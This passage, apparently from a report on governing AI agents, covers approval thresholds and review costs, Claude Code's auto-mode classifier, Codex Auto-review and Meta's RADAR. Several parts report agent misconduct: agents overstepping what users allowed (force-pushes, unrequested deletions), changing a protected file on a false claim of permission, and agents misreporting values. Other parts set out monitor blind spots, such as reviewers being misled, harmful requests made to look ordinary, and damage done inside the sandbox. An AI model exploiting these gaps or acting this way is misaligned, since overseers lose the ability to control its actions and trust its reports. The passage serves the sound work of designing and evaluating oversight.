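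Huang and colleagues measured whether deference led to mistakes, which neither of these experiments did. In their simulated clinic, five agents handled each case in turn. The first added risk scores, and the second proposed the correct treatment from clinical guidelines. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases and proposed a wrong treatment. The fourth audited the plan, and the fifth wrote the final version. The final plan was correct in all ten runs where the instructions to the last two agents did not mention the clinician's standing. It was wrong in all ten runs where the instructions to these agents described the clinician as highly experienced, while also noting that authorities can be wrong.

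The auditor was assigned only to check allergies, doses and similar details, so it was poorly placed to challenge the clinician's reasoning. But its assignment was the same in both sets of runs, so that limit cannot explain the difference between them. The experiment also illustrates the second premise, because the auditor and the agent that wrote the final plan both passed along an error that earlier evidence in the same file contradicted. The experiment used one pipeline and few runs, so a rate of ten out of ten should not be expected elsewhere.

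*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that authority labels made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether it was right or wrong. It also found that agreement among other agents on a wrong answer misled initially correct models more effectively than agreement on a right answer corrected initially wrong ones. A retailer that asks three agents to confirm a payment could therefore get a less accurate result than if it had asked one, unless each agent checks the invoice for itself.

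Experiments with newer models have produced more mixed results. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in simulated companies, reviewers received an identically worded incorrect conclusion in all 480 episodes. Only the reporting agent's identity varied: a vice-president of engineering with power over the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent with no title. The outcomes depended more on access to the evidence than on the reporter's rank. But reviewers facing the vice-president opened 140 evidence records, compared with 178 to 182 in the other conditions, and closed their cases fastest. A firm that recorded only its reviewers' verdicts could easily miss that rank had reduced checking.

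*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) compares how agents are influenced by another agent's behaviour and by a false claim of permission. The agents had to repair software but could not pass the required tests without changing a protected file, which their instructions forbade. Claude Fable 5.1 never changed the file. GPT-5.6 Sol was not influenced by learning that another agent had done so, but in one setting it acted on an unverified message granting permission in two of seven runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash acted on such a message once and then reversed the change. When three agents shared a message board, they usually checked each other's claims before acting. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they suggest that a model may be sceptical of its peers and still accept a false claim of authority.

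Secondhand claims of authority cause similar problems. In one task from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a teammate asks an agent to change a time limit, saying that the compliance team requires it but admitting that the written policy has not arrived. Qwen-3.8-Max called the claim "verbal and secondhand", kept the existing setting and asked for the document. MiniMax-M2.7 made the change. Across the study's tests of authority pressure, agents damaged correct work in 45.89% of cases. Asking the four questions would separate whether the compliance team may set the limit, which it probably may, from whether it has done so, for which the agent had only the teammate's word.

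Titles affect how models judge facts, so an organisation should remove them from the evidence a reviewer assesses. It can check separately that whoever approved the action had the authority to do so.

### Three objections to a common standard

#### Agents cannot all see the same evidence

Under a sensible least-privilege policy, the retailer's payments agent can read suppliers' bank details but its research agent can't. A reviewer without access to the underlying records may have to rely on what another agent reports.

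Such reports can be badly wrong. Huang and colleagues simulated two drones exploring a grid of good and bad squares. Only the first drone had the map, and it told the second what each target square was worth. Both were to maximise the team's score and, when options tied on that, their own. The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, including some in each of the eight runs, and the second could not check them. The drones had a reason to mislead each other that the retailer's agents may lack, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary businesses. But honest agents can also fail to pool what they know. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which groups of agents failed to combine evidence when each member held a different part of it.

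A common standard requires the same rules for every agent. It does not require equal access, which, as the objection shows, is neither possible nor desirable. The reviewer should treat any report it cannot check as unchecked, whichever agent wrote it. The retailer can often give the reviewer independent evidence without revealing the bank details, by having an ordinary program compare the account number on an invoice with the one on file and report only whether they match. Where no such check is possible, the reviewer has to take the uncertainty into account when deciding.

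#### A good track record is evidence

If one agent has been right far more often than another, its claims should carry more weight, and common rules can allow for this. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends basing any extra weight on an agent's past calibration (how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy) or its reliability at the task, not on a label. The same rule can apply to every agent, even though some will have better records.

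The record must concern the same kind of task, and someone must have checked the results, since an unnoticed error would otherwise count as a success. It can also take a long time to build. In the retailer's example, one payment in a hundred is bad. An agent with that error rate still has a 37% chance of making 100 good payments in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of an unbroken run falls below 5% only at about 300 payments, which would take 75 days at four payments a day. The research agent writes 1,000 notes a day and could build a long record within hours, but only for writing notes.

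A long record makes the payments agent's judgement more credible on average, but a fraudster who sends a convincing invoice is trying to make the agent misjudge that one. The reviewer should combine the record with the evidence about the particular invoice.

#### Full justification costs too much for trivial acts

If a person spent one minute reviewing the four answers for each research note, 1,000 notes a day would take almost 17 hours. In the earlier example, errors in unreviewed notes cost the retailer an average of $20 a day, so the review would cost far more than the errors.

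Frequent approval requests also lead people to approve by reflex. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a checkpoint for every low-level operation obscures the decision the reviewer is supposed to make.

This is a decisive objection to requiring a written justification for every action. It is weaker against common rules, because an organisation can answer the four questions once for a whole class of actions. The retailer might decide that any employee may ask for a price note, that the worst result is a small, correctable error, and that each note must include its source. A program can then check that a note belongs to this class and contains a source, so nobody has to read a justification.

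The saving depends on defining the class correctly. If agents can use notes to change supplier records, the worst result is no longer a $2 mistake, and the retailer must answer the questions again.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reads evidence

Claude Code's auto mode is a detailed example of evidence rules in use. Anthropic built it to reduce reflexive approval, since users accepted 93% of permission requests. Auto mode was optional at first, but according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, starting with version 2.1.283.

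Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers so that trivial ones don't need review. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do actions that match a user's narrow rules. Changes to files inside the project also run without a check, because programmers can review them through version control. The classifier model judges everything else, including general commands, web requests and subagent launches.

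Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass at the first stage, which saves the compute that the slower reasoning would use.

At both stages, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The surrounding software removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the main agent about suspicious content.

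In Anthropic's tests of other designs, the classifier did worse at catching unauthorised actions when it also read the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that the user had plainly requested. Auto mode withholds explanations and tool results to protect the classifier from bad evidence, but this also removes some useful evidence. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job's identifier in a real search result or made it up.

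The classifier's rules on consent are deliberately strict. Users authorise only what they say they authorise, and anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks "Can we fix this?" has not authorised a change. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job could belong to someone else.

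Anthropic keeps these interpretive rules the same for all users, but lets each organisation specify which systems it trusts, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The defaults include more than twenty rules for blocking actions, such as sending internal data outside the organisation or switching off logs. Two companies can apply the same test of whether the user asked for an upload and still reach different decisions, because one trusts the destination and the other does not.

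Delegation creates a problem for any reviewer that relies on the user's words. Suppose a user asks for a report on old files, and the orchestrator (the agent that assigns work to the others) tells a subagent to delete them. In the subagent's transcript, the orchestrator's instruction appears where a user's message would be. A classifier that read only this transcript would wrongly classify the deletion as requested by the user.

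Auto mode runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. The classifier can refuse the delegation. The classifier runs again on the subagent's full history of actions when the subagent returns its results, because hostile text in a file or web page may have redirected it while it worked. If the classifier finds a problem this time, auto mode still delivers the results but adds a warning. The warning cannot undo anything the subagent has already done, so the checks on its individual actions remain important.

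When auto mode blocks an action, the session normally continues. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode stops the agent and escalates to a person. If the agent is running unattended, auto mode ends the session.

### Consent that does not cover the action

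Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

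The second stage removed most of the false blocks but let more dangerous actions through. The false-block rate was 0.4%, or about 40 calls in 10,000. The 17% false-approval rate is much less certain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

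In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted "approval-shaped evidence" without checking that the approval covered the action. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to the code. The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, though the user had not mentioned overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated an earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

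The company considered auto mode a large improvement on running an agent with no checks, but arguably worse than careful human approval. It advised against replacing careful review of high-stakes systems with auto mode. A later section covers the August 2026 comparison of auto mode with human approvers.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the classifier's weak point. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's general aim was clear but the permitted target, the extent of the action or its risk was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the requests covered cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting leftover files. The team wrote 32 versions of each of these four tasks by combining four levels of precision in the request, four sizes of target and two levels of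 risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests, a Claude Opus model judged whether each action was authorised, and people verified its judgements.

The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a false-approval rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or 19.8%. Among the actions the classifier itself judged, the false-approval rate was still 70.3%.

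Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Their test deliberately placed authorised targets next to unauthorised ones, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Neither figure predicts how often auto mode would fail at a particular company, but together they suggest that its reliability depends heavily on how clearly people state what they permit.

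A better classifier might narrow the gap, but an organisation can also give the classifier less to interpret. The retailer could require each payment approval to name the invoice, the account, the amount and an expiry date. An ordinary program could then compare the approval with the proposed payment and refuse any mismatch. This would prevent a general instruction to "settle the supplier's account" from authorising a transfer to a new bank. The invoice could still be forged, so the reviewer would need separate evidence that the supplier had sent it.

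## How much evidence and review a decision needs

The retailer has the purchase order and delivery record for an invoice, but it could spend weeks collecting more evidence, such as by calling the supplier or hiring an accountant. It needs one rule for when it knows enough to pay and another for whether a further check is worthwhile. Both rules follow from what the retailer gains from a good action and loses from a bad one.

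### The approval threshold

An approval threshold is the highest probability of harm at which a firm still allows an action. Let p be the probability that the action is bad, B the gain if it is good and L the loss if it is bad. As before, a blocked action brings neither gain nor loss. An allowed action has an expected value of (1 − p)·B − p·L, which is positive when

p < B / (B + L).

| Action | Gain B | Loss L | Approval threshold | Odds of good to bad at the threshold |
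|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research note | $2 | $2 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Refund | $10 | $40 | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Merge | $100 | $1,900 | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| Payment | $500 | $49,500 | 1% | 99 to 1 |

When one action in a hundred is bad, an average payment is exactly at its threshold. The expected gain (0.99 × $500) and the expected loss (0.01 × $49,500) are both $495, so the retailer makes nothing on average from unreviewed payments. An average unreviewed merge is worth $80, and an average unreviewed refund is worth $9.50.

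An action has the same threshold whichever agent takes it. If the coding agent finds a way to pay a supplier, the 1% threshold applies to that payment too.

### One scale of evidence

Odds make it easier to compare evidence across actions. An action that is 10% likely to be bad has odds of 9 to 1 of being good. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the action is good divided by its probability if the action is bad.

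If the odds are already 9 to 1, a payment needs enough further evidence to multiply them by 11, because its threshold is 99 to 1. A merge has a threshold of 19 to 1, so the evidence must multiply the odds by about 2.1. A refund needs only 4 to 1 and a note 1 to 1, so neither requires more evidence.

Suppose a checking program marks each action "clear" or "warning" and is right 80% of the time, for good and bad actions alike. A "clear" is then four times as likely for a good action as for a bad one (0.8 / 0.2). It raises the odds that the action is good from 9:1 to 36:1, which leaves a 2.7% chance that the action is bad. That is low enough for a merge but too high for a payment, which needs more evidence. A "clear" from a program that was right 92% of the time would be just enough to approve the payment by itself.

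Two independent checks of the weaker kind would also be enough, because their ratios multiply to 16. But if both relied on the same supplier file, the second "clear" would add very little.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review buys more evidence at a price. Let d be the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches, f the share of good actions that the reviewer blocks, and c the cost of the review. If the retailer would otherwise allow the action, the review avoids the loss L with probability p·d and forfeits the gain B with probability (1 − p)·f. Its value is therefore

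p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c.

Suppose the retailer can use a model that catches 80% of bad actions for $0.05 a review, or a person who catches 95% for $5. Each blocks 1% of good actions. With p at 1%, the average value of each review is:

| Action | Model reviewer | Human reviewer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research note | −$0.05 | −$5.00 | No review |
| Refund | $0.17 | −$4.72 | Model |
| Merge | $14.16 | $12.06 | Model |
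| Payment | $391.00 | $460.30 | Person |

For merges, the model is the better choice by a small margin. A person would catch more bad merges, which is worth $2.85 a merge, but a person's review costs $4.95 more than the model's. If more than about 1.7% of merges were bad, the person would be the better choice, so the retailer might have a person review changes to the checkout page and leave the rest to the model. A person's review of a research note is never worth the money, because it costs $5 and can prevent a loss of only $2.

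A review can also make a doubtful action worth taking. Without further evidence, the retailer should refuse a payment that is 10% likely to be bad. A human reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that the payment is good by 19.8 (0.99 / 0.05). This reduces the risk to about 0.6%, so the retailer can pay. The model's approval multiplies those odds by only 4.95, which leaves the risk at 2.2%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. A person should check a figure when its chance of being wrong exceeds r + c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review. The rule has no term for false blocks, but it also implies that a single confidence cutoff for every field is not generally the best policy. The paper notes that a fuller model may need to include differences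 in reviewers' skill, queue delays and mistakes that reviewers introduce.

Even a 1% false-block rate means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out. About 55% of the actions that the retailer's model reviewer blocks would be good ones, because good actions are much more common than bad ones.

The catch rate d may also fall as the number of reviews rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that escalates 500 actions a day to one person can be less safe than one that escalates five. If tiredness cut the human reviewer's catch rate from 95% to 80%, their review of a payment would be worth $386, about $5 less than the model's review. Asking that person to also read research notes could therefore cost far more than $5 a note.

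The formula doesn't account for an unreviewed error leading to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the expected harm per unreviewed action increase with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Reviewing only some actions of a given kind can then be best, whereas without this effect a firm should review all of them if the expected harm exceeds the cost of review and none otherwise. In the book's low-stakes example, where the harm is about a third of the review cost, the firm should review roughly a fifth of the actions.

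The wrong account number in the previous section's research note is an error of this kind. If one bad note in a thousand led to a $49,500 fraud, the average loss from a bad note would rise from $2 to $51.50. Having a model review each note would then be worth about $0.34 per note, so the retailer should start doing it.

### How courts set the burden of proof

American law also separates the rules for judging evidence from the amount of proof required. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply to both civil and criminal trials in federal courts, with some exceptions, but the burden of proof differs. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

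In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely against their will. This standard is stricter than the ordinary civil standard but weaker than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. It found the ordinary civil standard too weak because a person wrongly committed would suffer much more than the state would from a mistake in the other direction. It rejected proof beyond a reasonable doubt because psychiatric diagnosis is seldom that certain, and the state might have been unable to commit people who needed treatment.

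The ordinary civil standard corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which is right when the two errors are equally harmful, as they are for the retailer's notes. Courts do not usually give numbers for the stricter standards.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) addressed how much checking a decision needs. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing written records, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed his interest in the benefits; the risk of error and the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. These three factors roughly match L, p·d and c in the retailer's formula. Eldridge lost, partly because such decisions usually relied on doctors' written reports. The government could also partly reverse a mistake, because claimants could have a full hearing later and receive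 back pay if they won.

The Court, though, was weighing one party's interest against another's, whereas the gains and losses in the retailer's example are all its own. A firm that uses the formula has to include harm to other people in L.

### What happens when a model is told the costs

In the formulas, p depends only on the evidence, and the costs determine how to act on it. A firm that uses a model as a reviewer might state the cost of each error and ask, in the same prompt, how likely a change is to fail and whether to accept it. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stating the costs distorts the model's probability estimate.

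The team collected 720 patches (proposed code changes) for 360 software issues, with one patch per issue that had passed an automated test suite and one that had failed. Four model reviewers estimated the chance that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. One prompt treated accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one as equally bad, which puts the threshold for rejection at a 50% chance of failure. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad, which lowers the threshold to about 9.1% (1/11). The prompts were otherwise identical.

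In 400 such comparisons per reviewer, changing the costs moved the stated probability of failure by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation, because the reviewers also changed their answers when they saw an identical prompt twice. After the researchers subtracted that variation, the movement was 2.0 to 6.8 points, and for DeepSeek it could have been zero.

The reviewers' decisions were nevertheless poor. The table gives the average loss per pair of patches when accepting a bad patch adds 10 to the loss and rejecting a good one adds 1. Rejecting both patches would give a loss of 1.

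| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decision | 9.1% threshold applied to its high-cost estimate | 9.1% threshold applied to its equal-cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Every reviewer did worse than rejecting everything would have. Applying the threshold to their estimates in code helped very little (middle column), so the main fault was in the estimates. Three of the four reviewers gave lower failure probabilities on average when accepting a failure had worse consequences, whereas a cautious reviewer would have given higher ones. Mistral sometimes gave the threshold itself as its estimate. When a second model had marked the patch as clear, Mistral estimated exactly 9.1% in 37 of the 80 cases where the prompt gave that threshold, and in none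 of the 80 matching cases with a different threshold.

Kudum and colleagues also tested a system that separates the steps. The reviewer estimates the risk without seeing the costs, a second model makes its own estimate, and a program combines the two and applies the threshold. At equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and made better decisions than one that used only the reviewer's estimate. At ten-to-one costs, it accepted none. Separating the steps prevented bad approvals, but the estimates were not good enough to justify accepting any patches at that threshold.

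By design, half of the study's patches were bad, so a reviewer needed evidence with a factor of more than 10 before accepting one. If only 1% of the retailer's merges are bad, an average merge already meets its 5% threshold. The study also changed the costs and the stated threshold together, so it's unclear which affected the estimates. Even so, the safer design is to ask the model for a probability without mentioning the costs and let a program do the remaining calculations. When a reviewer and a program both updated the odds using the same warning signal with a stated reliability, the program's estimates were more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

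Smaller models have trouble even with the last step. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Training on worked examples greatly reduced these errors, though less reliably when a problem presented the costs in an unfamiliar way.

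Telling a model that the stakes are high does not reliably make it careful. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier study, RiskEval, in which models declined to answer at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty for a mistake. The paper also cites other work in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

### How accurate the probabilities must be

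Two papers support the objection that this approach takes its probabilities from fallible reviewers. A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether its answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than a calibrated measure did. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, human reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

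An error in a probability matters only if it changes the decision. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with failed software tests at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. A failure may be a real fault or a random glitch. Dismissing a real fault wastes two hours of a developer's time, withdrawing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes either way. Asking a person therefore takes the least time on average when the chance of a real fault is between 12.5% and 75%. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate of 30% still leads to the right decision. If the true chance is 70%, an estimate of 80% leads to withdrawing the change when asking would be better, but this wastes only about three minutes on average.

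The same is true for the retailer's refunds, where an estimate of 2% is as good as 15% because both are below the 20% threshold. For a payment, an estimate of 0.5% when the true risk is 2% would cost the retailer an average of $500. Average accuracy across all actions is therefore a poor basis for choosing a payments reviewer. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) makes the general point that average error does not determine how much loss a model's decisions will cause. The retailer should test a payments reviewer on cases with risks near 1%, and ask for more evidence when it can't tell whether a payment's risk is above or below the threshold.

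### Losses that are hard to price

The retailer may not know what a broken checkout page costs, since some customers come back later and others never do, but a range is often enough. With the example's other figures fixed, a model's review of a refund is worth its cost if a bad refund costs more than about $19. For any action with a 1% risk, a person is a better reviewer than the model only if the loss exceeds $3,300. Even if the estimated loss from a bad payment were ten times too high, a person would still be the right reviewer. The $1,900 estimate for merges needs more care because it is not far below the point where the choice of reviewer changes.

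A range is no help if the firm leaves out a whole category of loss, such as the harm to customers when an agent exposes their addresses. The firm also shouldn't expect a model to notice that a cost is missing. Yamin and colleagues tested models on decisions such as whether to offer a struggling student extra support. If needless support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, the college should offer support once the chance of dropping out reaches 9.1%. In half of the cases, the team replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, so that no threshold could be calculated. Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. A simpler solution is an ordinary program that calculates a threshold only after someone has entered both costs.

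### Harms that should not be traded off

However large L is, B/(B + L) stays above zero, so a large enough gain can justify any harm. Many people would reject this for some actions. For example, a retailer should not sell records of its customers' medical purchases to an employer just because the price is high.

Setting L to infinity would lower the threshold to zero. Since almost anything an agent does has some tiny chance of exposing private data, the agent could do nothing. A more workable rule prohibits particular acts, such as sending customer records outside the company, and a program can enforce it before anyone calculates a probability. The retailer still needs a threshold for permitted acts that could expose records by accident.

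A prohibition also blocks some legitimate requests, such as when a hospital urgently needs to know what a poisoned customer bought. Someone needs the authority to change the rule, but the agent requesting an exception should not have it.

### Letting evidence set an agent's authority

A firm can also put a fixed limit on an agent's authority and let evidence about the agent determine how much authority it may use within that limit. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call the limit a ceiling, which the user sets when granting authority. The agent's active authority can shrink below the ceiling at any time, but it can grow only if specified evidence supports the increase. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

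For example, the retailer could set a ceiling of $50,000 per payment and start the payments agent with a limit of $1,000. Several hundred good payments might justify a higher limit, but a $60,000 payment would require a new grant from the retailer, however good the agent's record. In the formula, a good record lowers the estimate of p, while the ceiling limits L even if the record is misleading.

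The ceiling is necessary because agents often produce the evidence about their own performance. An agent might write the tests it then passes, or keep the log that shows no errors. Even an accurate record of competence does not establish that the agent will resist hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Zhang and Zhang therefore use such evidence to allocate authority below the ceiling, but not as a guarantee against an attacker. For a tighter guarantee, they require something the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

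The paper proves that an agent cannot exceed its ceiling, however it changes, if every protected action passes through a monitor outside the agent's control and the monitor correctly limits what each action can do. The second section's examples of agents avoiding command checks show that real products may not meet those conditions. The paper presents a formal model and reports no measurements.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* explains in detail how evidence should change an agent's authority. It distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current situation. For example, a test of a trading agent in calm markets may be valid but provide only weak evidence of how the agent will perform in a crash. Only evidence that is both valid and applicable can support a claim about the agent. The firm's policy then uses the supported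 claims to set the agent's level of authority below the ceiling.

In the paper, Mehdi Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated stockbroker. No order could exceed $30,000, and policy initially let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market entered a condition that the agent's evaluation had not covered, the system withdrew live trading, even though the agent itself had not changed. The agent could then only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, subject to human approval. The system restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect on that authority.

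Another test applied two policies to the same evidence of a market change. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The evidence had the same meaning under both policies, but they allowed different levels of risk.

The prototype also rejected an order that the system had approved before reducing the agent's authority. Each approval carried a version number, and the one for this order was out of date by the time the order reached the final check. Checking the version is useful wherever approved actions wait in a queue, as a payment might overnight.

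These scripted tests show that the software followed its rules in one simulated setting. They did not test whether a monitor would recognise a real market disruption in time, or whether the lower limits would reduce losses. Someone still has to choose the ceiling, which Zhang and Zhang acknowledge is difficult because a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

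## Review scaled to risk in practice

The formulas in the previous section require a probability of harm and a loss for every action. An organisation whose agents take thousands of actions a day can't estimate both each time, so it needs a quicker way to sort actions into review levels. OpenAI sorts its programming agent's actions by where they take effect, and Meta sorts code changes by predicted risk. A research system for healthcare lets the agents examining a case decide whether it needs more review, and European law sorts AI systems by their purpose.

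### Sorting by place

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox. It can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it must ask before doing anything else, such as contacting a website. Until April 2026, users either answered these requests themselves or switched to Full Access mode, which removes the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent answers the requests.

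Actions Codex takes inside its sandbox get no review. A model reviews requests to act outside it. If the model refuses a request and Codex can't find a safer way to continue, Codex asks the user. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, lists the requests that go to the model, including edits outside the permitted folders, blocked network requests and visits to new websites. The feature changes who reviews a request but gives Codex no new permissions. Requests to operate another application on the user's computer still go to the user.

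The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It therefore has more evidence than the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, but is also more exposed to misleading text.

User authorisation can justify a risky action. In an account of how its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself, and high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. For example, deleting a database is dangerous, but the user may have asked for it. An explicit request makes the deletion less likely to be a mistake, though it does not reduce the loss if the user named the wrong database.

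A user can also approve an action that the reviewer has refused. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer takes it into account when reviewing the action again. The reviewer can still refuse if company policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, so it can't keep submitting requests until one is approved.

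Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. The ratios depend on the type of work and how the organisation sets up the sandbox.

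OpenAI also tested whether the reviewer would refuse actions that it should refuse:

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Artificial cases of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Artificial attacks through hostile instructions, aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| The same kind of attack, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
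| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the misses in the third row to actions the reviewer did not consider serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. MonitoringBench counts the reviewer as successful if it would reject any action in a run, which is easier than identifying the harmful action.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, the reviewer wrongly blocked the other 0.9%. But people often approve requests out of habit, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of them.

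OpenAI gives no false-approval rate for real work. If all seven denials in the snapshot were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of bad requests, it would have missed fewer than one (7 / 0.903 ≈ 7.75). But that rate comes from artificial cases and may not hold for real work. Auto mode's results, for example, differed greatly between two sets of actions.

The figures also leave out any harm inside the sandbox, where Codex could still delete a programmer's unsaved work. Users can also weaken the sandbox by creating exceptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. A Python program can do almost anything, so this exception removes most of the sandbox's protection. OpenAI recommends narrow exceptions, such as one testing command or one extra folder.

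OpenAI cautions that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since its testers sometimes managed to mislead the reviewer into approving a command. OpenAI also does not consider the feature a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. OpenAI recommends other forms of monitoring for these risks.

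### Sorting by predicted risk

At Meta, code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and the company attributes over 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR that lets some changes into the codebase without human review.

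RADAR relies on a Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed code change). A machine-learning model predicts how likely each change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident (a failure in a live service). Meta expresses the score as a percentile, so with a threshold of P20, only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk can qualify.

The requirements depend on where the change comes from:

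| Source of the change | Risk threshold | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same kind of edit each time | None | People approve the program in advance |
| An AI agent | P20 | A language model must approve the change |
| An AI agent following instructions with a strong safety record | P50 | A language model must approve, and a daily limit applies |
| A person | P5 by default | An eligible author, and a language model must approve |

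People face the strictest threshold in the table. Meta calls a set of instructions for an AI agent a runbook. Each runbook covers one type of change, such as removing unused code, so Meta can build up a record for that type. A runbook's changes can skip human review only after 60 days with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people.

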